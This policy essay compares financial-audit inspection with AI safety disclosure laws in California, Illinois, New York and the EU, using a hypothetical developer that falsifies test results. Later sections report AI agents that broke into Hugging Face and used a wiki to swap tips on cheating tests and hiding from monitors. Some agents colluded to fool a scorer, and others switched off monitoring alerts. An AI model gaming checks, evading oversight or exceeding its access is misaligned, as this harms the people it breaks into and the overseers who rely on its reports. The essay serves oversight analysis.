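Some governments let PCAOB inspectors into their countries and others refused, which makes it possible to test whether inspection works by studying foreign companies with shares on the US market. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares these companies' auditors in the two groups of countries. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed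 fewer signs of manipulated profits. We would expect better auditing to produce these results, but countries that let inspectors in may differ in other ways, and auditors worried about inspection might also issue more warnings than they should.

The inspections are now changing. In January 2026 the SEC appointed three new PCAOB board members and a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at the audit firm EY. It also cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. Enforcement actions had already declined in 2025, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*.

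Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on the files of individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control, its procedures for making sure that audits are done properly. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis regards these systems as the foundation of the new approach, and that the SEC approved amendments to the rule on them on 2 November 2026. In June the PCAOB had proposed no longer requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their systems, according to Corso (2026) in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. If that requirement is dropped, the PCAOB will rely more on these systems while they receive less outside scrutiny.

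There is a reasonable case for looking at systems, because a large firm uses the same procedures in thousands of audits, and correcting one bad procedure may do more good than criticising one bad file. The audits also seem to be improving. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member pointed out that preliminary results for 2024 and 2025 showed fewer deficiencies at the large firms, and argued that this justified a smaller budget. But the audits may have improved because inspectors were reading the files, in which case reading fewer could reverse the improvement.

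The Financial Times' *US regulator’s change of tack comes with risk of obscuring audit flaws* (2026) states the main objection in its headline. The objection resembles Power's complaint about audits that examine paperwork, because an inspector could approve the audit firm's rule about writing to customers without noticing that nobody had written to Brennock's customers. In the Gujarat experiment, colleges repeated the actual readings, so it supports inspecting individual audits but offers no direct evidence for inspecting firms' rules instead.

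Companies could also lose information that helps them judge auditors. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and they described trends in its inspection findings as particularly useful for comparing their auditor with its rivals. In spring 2026 the board asked the public what its reports should contain under a system-based approach, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). If the new reports include less about how many audits went wrong, directors who want a strict auditor will find it harder to choose one.

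### What accountants can take for granted

An auditor who questions Brennock's $5 million can consult accounting standards that define when a company may record a sale. Two competent accountants with the same documents will usually agree. They argue about estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, but within limits the profession has worked out over decades. There are no comparable standards for checking Larkfield's claim that Heron refused 98% of dangerous requests. Two testers could disagree about which requests to include, how hard to press the model, and whether an apology followed by half an answer counts as a refusal.

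Sales also leave records that the company doesn't control, held by the customer, the bank and the haulage firm, so a forger has to make several sets of documents agree. A safety test may leave no record outside the developer's computers. If Larkfield deletes the results of the hacking test, the auditor can't get them from an outside party, as it could write to a customer to confirm a sale.

Investors also scrutinise accounts, without a legislature having to organise it. They lose money when accounts are false, and short sellers can make money by proving it. The people at risk from a false figure in Heron's system card are mostly strangers to Larkfield who would never read the card, and they might not be harmed for years, or at all. Larkfield's shareholders benefit from its revenue, so they could gain from an exaggerated safety claim until it was exposed. If only a third of frauds come to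 light with the help of investors, settled standards and outside records, an audit of safety claims without them could easily do worse.

Gujarat is a more encouraging precedent on the last point. Repeat measurements made the auditors more honest even though the people living downstream of the factories had no shares to sell and could not read the audit reports. But the colleges that took those measurements could use the same instrument in the same pipe and expect a similar reading. This kind of check works for a safety claim only if a second tester can repeat the measurement.

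## What AI safety laws let governments and auditors check

Few of the laws that require safety reports from AI developers require anyone to repeat the developers' measurements. California, New York and Illinois make developers publish much the same documents, but of the three only Illinois requires an outside audit. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish less, but it lets officials demand documents and test the models.

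The three states define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic" risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the states' threshold, whatever the company's revenue. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models to pass the states' threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. According to Mondaq, the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

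| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must disclose | Safety framework, a report with each model, critical incidents | Much the same | Much the same, plus a summary of each audit | Technical documents to officials on request, serious incidents, a public summary of training data |
| Rule on false statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith | Modelled on California's | Modelled on California's | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to officials |
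| Power to demand documents | None in the Act | No clear mechanism | The full audit report | Yes (Article 91) |
| Power to test models | None | None | None | Yes (Article 92) |
| Audit duty | None | None | Every year from 2028 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
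| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

The state columns look alike because all three laws use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law started out tougher. In September 2025, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The current law allows up to $1 million and $3 million.

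### Heron's system card under SB 53

Suppose Larkfield counts as a large frontier developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires it to publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could be dangerous, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases Heron, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

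A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Heron's pathogen test is clearly about such a risk, so the invented 98% would break the ban on materially false statements.

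It is less clear whether omitting the hacking test breaks the law. Larkfield has to summarise only the assessments it carried out under its framework. If the framework promised a hacking test, leaving out the result breaks the law. If an engineer ran the test on her own initiative, Larkfield can argue that the duty never covered it. It can also argue that breaking into 9 of 20 networks doesn't show a risk of a billion dollars' damage.

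The ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so the sentence about "outside experts" might break it if the difference between two contractors and a proper evaluation is material. SB 53 excuses a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Larkfield's staff were honest about the pathogen figure that the faulty scoring program produced, but a court might think it unreasonable to publish such a figure without reading a few dozen of the replies.

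SB 53 bans every frontier developer from lying about its models' risks, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that broke this ban would therefore not face a fine under SB 53.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If Heron escaped and broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone, Larkfield would have to decide whether the clause on deception applied. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that the governor has asked experts about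 adding loss-of-control incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests the state isn't confident that the present definition covers them.

### What the legislature took out

SB 53 nearly included an audit duty. In July 2025 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to amendments that would have required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Each large developer would have hired an independent auditor every year to report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to determine compliance. The auditor could have seen everything the developer produced to comply with the law and any other material reasonably necessary, and would have sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days.

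The delay until 2030 would have given the small auditing profession time to grow. The committee argued that governments can create demand for a useful service when the market does not.

By September, the bill no longer required audits. In its analysis of the later text, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The ban on false statements gained an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company, and instead had to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

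The fall in the penalty was less dramatic than it sounds. The July draft had several tiers:

| Type of violation in the July draft | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000 |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 |
| Knowing, with such a risk, first time | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, repeated | $10 million |

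The final law caps all penalties at $1 million. The July draft would have allowed up to ten times as much for a company that repeatedly told dangerous lies, but at most $100,000 for a company that knowingly published a false figure without creating a material risk, so the final law is tougher on that kind of lie.

Another, less noticed deletion was the July draft's requirement that developers disclose how much time and access they gave outside evaluators before release, whether the evaluators were independent, and what limits they put on the evaluators' work. Under that requirement, Larkfield would have had to disclose that two contractors spent an afternoon with an earlier version of Heron. The final law requires developers to disclose only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which makes it much easier to give a flattering answer. The deleted requirement would have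 been an easy way to prevent half-truths, since it needed no inspectors.

The state chamber of commerce and two technology associations still objected to the September text. They complained that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal the confidential summaries. Both concerns are fair, but neither is a reason to prevent officials who receive a summary from asking for the assessment behind it.

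### Can California verify what developers tell it?

Two accounts of SB 53 disagree about how far it allows verification. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says the law's approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance.

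The Act's text supports the second account. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may review reports from the public. The Act doesn't let the office demand the records behind a report, enter a building or test a model. The Attorney General can sue for penalties, but the Act gives him no special power to gather evidence before suing.

One clause of SB 53 comes close to a power to verify. A developer can black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full version for five years. The Act doesn't oblige it to show that version to anyone. SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies, so the legislature already had wording for such a power. The duty to keep records also covers only what the company blacks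 out, so SB 53 would not stop Larkfield from deleting the logs of the pathogen test a month after publishing the 98% figure. Other law may forbid a company to destroy evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

The Attorney General does have a separate power under California's Government Code, which lets heads of state departments investigate suspected violations and subpoena documents and witnesses before filing a lawsuit. SB 53 leaves this power intact because, by its terms, it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law. The Attorney General could subpoena the logs if an engineer reported that somebody had changed Heron's refusal rate. Once he sues a company, as he did OpenAI in November 2026, he can also demand evidence through ordinary pre-trial discovery.

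California can therefore verify some claims, but it could have done so under older law even without SB 53's enforcement provisions. SB 53 does give the Attorney General more to investigate, because it requires specific statements and makes false ones illegal. A subpoena is still a poor substitute for routine checks, because he needs a reason to suspect a particular company and some idea of which records to request. A subpoena gives him existing records and testimony, but he would need a further power to have his own experts rerun the pathogen test on a version that Larkfield never released.

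The Carnegie report may be describing, more broadly, a policy that California is still building. It also says that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, also co-led the expert report that the legislature set out to implement, which recommended more verification than the legislature enacted.

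Americans for Responsible Innovation also points out that a company can drop a commitment from its framework by publishing a new version. SB 53 requires the company to justify a material change within 30 days, but not to get anyone's approval. If Larkfield found six weeks of outside testing inconvenient, it could change its framework to require only two. An investigator who later compared its conduct with the new framework would find that it had complied.

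### Who can safely report a false disclosure

California has few powers to look for false statements, so it depends heavily on employees to report them. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a covered employee for disclosing that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe this is protected even if she turns out to be wrong.

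If Larkfield sacks her and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. Larkfield must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have sacked her anyway. This demanding standard helps employees a great deal, because a company can usually find some complaint about anyone's work. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay her legal fees if she wins.

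Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with its directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in the report. The Attorney General runs a hotline for people who prefer to report outside the company, and must keep a caller's identity confidential during the first review.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who ran Heron's hacking test probably qualifies, but an accountant who overhears a manager discussing the changed figure does not. An older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, may protect the accountant, since it covers any employee who reports a violation of the law. SB 53 doesn't protect either of them for talking to a newspaper, because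 it covers only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people within the company.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, but the final law does not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the law therefore leaves out auditors and the outside specialists whom companies hire to attack their models. The two contractors who tested Heron are well placed to know how misleading Larkfield's sentence is, but SB 53 doesn't protect them if they disclose it. Illinois does protect contractors, according to Mondaq.

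Business groups made the opposite criticism, arguing that California's existing whistleblower laws were already strong and that special rules for one industry would cause confusion. They also thought that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, because researchers working on new technology often disagree about what is risky. The argument that existing laws were strong is somewhat persuasive for employees who report a broken law, which section 1102.5 already covers, but much less so for those who report dangerous but legal conduct, who would otherwise have little protection.

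### An audit duty in Illinois

From January 2028, SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to have an independent audit each year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves. The House passed the bill 110 to 0, and the Senate's first vote was 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

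The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and neither she nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving her report, and must give the full report to the state's emergency management agency or the attorney general on request. A company that crosses the threshold after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies, according to Wilson Sonsini.

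Officials can therefore compare the published summary with the full report. If the auditor wrote that Larkfield's scoring program was unreliable and the summary said only that she had "identified opportunities for improvement", the attorney general could find out. The public would have more trouble finding out, because the Act exempts some related information from the state's freedom of information law.

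The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act and its own framework. An auditor checking that Larkfield ran the tests it promised could find the missing hacking result by comparing the list of promised tests with the card. She would find the scoring fault only if she considered it part of her job to read the replies, and "generally accepted auditing standards" for such work barely exist. Illinois has dealt with only part of the problem, because Larkfield also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

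### Rules for auditors in California, but no duty to hire one

California approached auditing from the other end, with its two laws of September 2026 on who may audit AI companies.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or perform these audits. According to Mondaq, the independence rules bar auditors from evaluating their own earlier work or having a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The rules also bar an audit firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for what the audit covers. If Larkfield's head of testing left for an audit firm in March, he could not audit Larkfield's tests until the following March.

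The auditor must set out each report's scope, results, supporting documents and limitations, and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The auditor must keep the report and the evidence for at least ten years, twice as long as SB 53 requires developers to keep information they redact. The state can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the register.

The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate auditors as independent verification organisations. To qualify, auditors must show expertise in AI risks and in ways of measuring them. They must then report every year on their methods, their governance and any funding that bears on their independence. If somebody sues a developer over harm its model caused, an audit under this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. Lawyers don't yet know how much weight courts will give these audits, so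 it's hard to say how many developers will volunteer for one.

No developer has to hire any of these auditors. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and SB 813 offers developers that buy an audit a possible advantage in court. The clause that the legislature cut from SB 53 would have required developers to buy one. SB 53 still requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess risks, but a company could comply by writing that it rarely uses them.

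Newsom brought the preparations forward with Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September 2026. The state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also told officials and outside experts to consider whether the law should require auditors to work inside the leading developers, whether they should verify safety frameworks and reports, and whether models need an emergency shutdown mechanism. The shutdown idea was part of SB 1047, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

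The experts answered on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that they also want the state to license auditors, protect contractors and former employees who blow the whistle, and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

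They also suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire their own. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing a month earlier that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the work continues. AB 1405's conflict-of-interest rules don't remove this pressure. Assigning auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would help much more.

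From 7 December, legislators could introduce bills to enact these recommendations, but SB 53's history suggests that a bill may lose its audit requirements before it reaches the governor.

### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the kind of power that California's drafters left out. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for the technical documents the Act requires, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

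If the documents don't provide enough information, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also use this power to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the scientists who advise it. The Commission can ask for access through the interface that paying customers use, or for deeper access, including to the source code.

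Article 101 sets fines for developers that intentionally or negligently give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, fail to comply with a request, or deny it access for an evaluation.

Suppose the Commission asks Larkfield for the results of every test of Heron's ability to break into computer networks. If Larkfield leaves out the test in which Heron broke into 9 of 20, it risks a fine for an incomplete answer, even if everything it sent is true. SB 53 deals with omissions less directly, because Larkfield could dispute whether its framework covered the test. If the Commission doubts the 98% figure, it can have experts send Heron the 400 requests again, which would expose the faulty scoring program. Good faith alone wouldn't protect Larkfield, because it could have answered honestly and still been negligent.

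The fine for misleading information covers what a developer tells the Commission, but not everything it tells the public. If Larkfield publishes a false system card and the Commission doesn't ask about it, Article 91 has no effect. The Act also requires no regular audit of these models, so the Commission has to decide whom to question and what to ask. It has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026. India's information commissions also have strong legal powers but hardly ever punish a bad answer, so we can't tell from the AI Act's text how much checking the Commission will do.

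### Washington relies on voluntary commitments

No American federal law gives officials comparable powers over frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the September 2026 accord between the White House and AI companies is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise by shutting out its auditors would not be breaking a law. Mondaq describes a separate executive order by President Trump that set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

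A federal law could also weaken state laws. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it. If Congress copied California's publication duties and barred the states from adding their own requirements, Illinois could lose its audits before the first one took place.

### Fining a $10 million misstatement

Suppose a false safety claim earns Larkfield $10 million. Under SB 53 the most that a single violation can cost is $1 million. Even if Larkfield were certain to be caught, it would come out

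$10 million − $1 million = $9 million

ahead. The $3 million that Illinois and New York can charge for a later violation would still leave it with $7 million. No improvement in detection can make a single fine of this size deter a lie this valuable.

Now suppose that Larkfield has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion and tells the same lie in an answer to the European Commission. The maximum fine is

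0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million,

so by the earlier formula the lie stops paying once the detection probability exceeds 10/600, or about 1.7%. That is a low bar, but it assumes the maximum. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate to how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. If Larkfield expected a fine of $60 million, the necessary probability would be about 17%.

SB 53's penalty limit applies to each violation, and a single deception can involve several. If Larkfield promises in its framework to run a hacking test before release, skips the test and then claims to have done it, it has both failed to comply with its framework and made a false statement about its compliance. If its report on the model is incomplete as a result, that might be a third violation. Three violations would raise the maximum penalty to $3 million, which is still far too little.

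Repetition could raise the total further, since the ban covers any statement about catastrophic risk, including in blog posts and interviews. The Act doesn't specify how to count a repeated claim. A court might decide that one false figure is one violation, however often the company prints it. If it instead treated each repetition as a violation, eleven statements at the maximum penalty would cost Larkfield $11 million, enough to deter it if detection were certain. At the detection rate of one in three that Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, deterring it would take more than 30 statements.

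The risk of losing customers, or of being sued by investors if it had sold shares, would probably deter Larkfield more than these fines. But someone would first have to discover the lie, and SB 53 gives officials no new way to do that, so the chance of detection in California is low. Illinois's audits should improve the chance of detection from 2028, but a company facing a fine of only $1 million or $3 million could still decide that a valuable lie was worth the risk.

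## How accurate and complete AI developers' safety disclosures have been

Stronger powers to check disclosures would matter less if AI developers already told the whole truth about their models' risks. Researchers can read what the companies publish and note what is missing, but they need outside evidence to judge whether the published claims are true. They got some in 2026, when victims, journalists and state officials gave their own accounts of how AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) had broken into systems without permission.

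### Marks for promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published one. The researchers drew 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs itself. They marked each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion and weighted the four areas equally. Two researchers gave the first marks, and two more checked them for consistency.

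The median score among the twelve companies was 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately used a standard that industries with decades of experience have met and AI companies have not. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best answer to each criterion from among the twelve.

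Suppose there were two companies and two equally important criteria. One company scores 75% and 0%, and the other scores 25% and 50%. Both average 37.5%, but a company that copied the better answer each time would score

(75 + 50) / 2 = 62.5%.

For the real frameworks, this figure was 54%, three times the median. Most of the companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting commitments a competitor has already made.

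The companies lost many marks for vague wording. In several frameworks, the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". If Larkfield's framework says that it may consider delaying a dangerous model, no investigator could show that Larkfield broke the promise. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and close to zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

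These marks depend on what the raters chose to count. Meta and Google DeepMind got almost the same mark here, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%, because it also looked at the companies' research and other documents. SaferAI, the organisation where the researchers did this work, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The study discloses this, and it publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each mark so that readers can challenge it. The marks are also going out of date. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

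Stelling and colleagues graded what the frameworks promise, and they note that a company might do more or less than it promises. If one company promised six weeks of outside testing and skipped it, while a rival promised nothing and did six weeks, the first would get the higher mark. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a system card. Anyone could see that the card was missing. If xAI had published a card with invented results, its mark would have been the same, but outsiders would have had much more trouble detecting the deception.

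OpenAI had the second-highest mark overall and the highest for identifying risks. The following July, its agents attacked another company, and OpenAI took a week to notice. This was partly foreseeable from the study, which had found that all the companies' plans for dealing with models that escape human control were badly underdeveloped.

### Not knowing and not telling

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems earlier that week and reached some internal datasets and passwords (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet.

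The table shows how the public learned of this attack and of related events at OpenAI.

| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used a German wiki as a message board | About two months, until at least June | Weeks before the press report, according to employees | By 7 September | Reuters |
| Agents caused an outage in OpenAI's internal store of software packages | Early July | After investigating the outage | 5 August | OpenAI |
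| Agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI failed to notice the attack for days | 11 to 20 July | 20 July | By 25 July | Reuters |

The dates for the attack on Hugging Face come mostly from OpenAI's own report of 26 August, as described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover its agents' role and one more day to tell the public.

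A power to demand documents would have made no difference during those nine days. If an official had asked OpenAI on 18 July whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company could have sincerely answered no. The evidence was on its servers, where the agents had been leaving one another messages since 8 July, but staff had not connected it with the attack. An inspector could have found those messages, but only if they had a reason to look there. A duty to monitor agents closely would have helped more, because OpenAI had to discover its agents' role before it could disclose it.

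OpenAI's agents overloaded the package store a few days before the attack, and the resulting investigation showed they had compromised it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI described this at a security conference on 5 August. Its first statement, on 21 July, said the models had escaped through a flaw in this software but did not mention the outage. The August report also conceded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have left that out, although journalists had already embarrassed OpenAI by then. In July, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) had reported that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging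 Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI.

OpenAI's handling of its agents' activity on a German wiki is a clearer case of non-disclosure. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant site about programming, using it to swap advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others. Independent researchers who studied the site found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI's web addresses had viewed it. They took this as a sign that OpenAI had found its agents there and shut them down.

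OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say in its statement when it had learned of the incident. The company argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for deciding which incidents to report.

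The second part of that argument is fair, because a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents will see a lot of odd behaviour, and publishing all of it would bury the important cases. But two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar incidents. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer. The lack of an industry standard is a much weaker excuse for leaving out the wiki incident once someone has asked that question.

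The European Commission, which can fine developers that fail to report serious incidents, confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki. Nolan notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived. If it arrived before the Reuters story, a legal duty obtained information that a polite letter had not. If it arrived afterwards, the duty may have achieved very little. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, pointed out that the American transparency laws would not have covered these events.

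On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents. The company promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Early the next month OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The framework was meant to bring out damaging information of this kind, and no law clearly required OpenAI to publish it. However, the framework is voluntary, and it came after the press had exposed the wiki.

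OpenAI dominates this record partly because a victim went public, employees talked to reporters and several governments asked questions. The record is therefore a poor basis for ranking developers. A company with no known incidents may have safer models or may have faced less scrutiny. OpenAI says that every major AI developer has identified the same problem, and other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

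### How OpenAI's account changed

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI called its findings preliminary, and later work changed them considerably. Much of that work came from METR, which published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. Two METR researchers worked on it with a third from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI released its own technical report the same day, with a summary called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

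| Question | OpenAI's first statement | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack? | To get the solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked (METR) |
| Which model led the attack? | An "even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol | A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 28 July), comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, 26 August) |
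| How many agents took part? | No figure | About 700 (METR) |
| When did OpenAI find out? | No date | 20 July (Forlini, from OpenAI's report) |
| Which other services were involved? | None named | Four accounts on four services (OpenAI, 28 July) |

The revised account of the agents' motive matters most for safety. OpenAI had written that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they spent most of their effort trying to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. Hundreds of agents working together to falsify the evidence of what they did would threaten almost any system for checking AI, which makes this more serious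 than an agent stealing an answer to a test.

On 29 July, Fortune (2026) was still repeating OpenAI's first explanation, that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI added dated updates to the top of its statement and left the original wording below. This is honest about what OpenAI first wrote, but it leaves the old explanation on the page, and readers have to follow a link to find the newer one.

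The statement was also vague about who had discovered the attack. It said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and then that Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies spoke. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), citing OpenAI's conference talk, explains that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. These accounts can all be true, because an alarm inside OpenAI led its staff to the credentials, and they learned from Hugging Face's answer what the credentials had been used for. But someone who read only the word "internally" would give OpenAI's monitoring too much credit.

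Nothing suggests that OpenAI made up any part of its statement. The attack was complicated, and the company published what it knew one day after finding evidence that its own agents were responsible, when its understanding was still incomplete. If the law had punished every mistake in the statement, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised it to wait until late August, which would have given other companies five weeks' less warning. A better rule would let developers publish early and require them to correct what turns out to be wrong.

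Hugging Face could check part of what happened because the agents had left traces on its servers, which OpenAI did not control. It published a detailed technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini notes that this account contained specific code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, whereas OpenAI's report had none of the code. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own systems. Finding out why they did it required reading their reasoning, and only OpenAI had copies of that.

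### METR's six days at OpenAI

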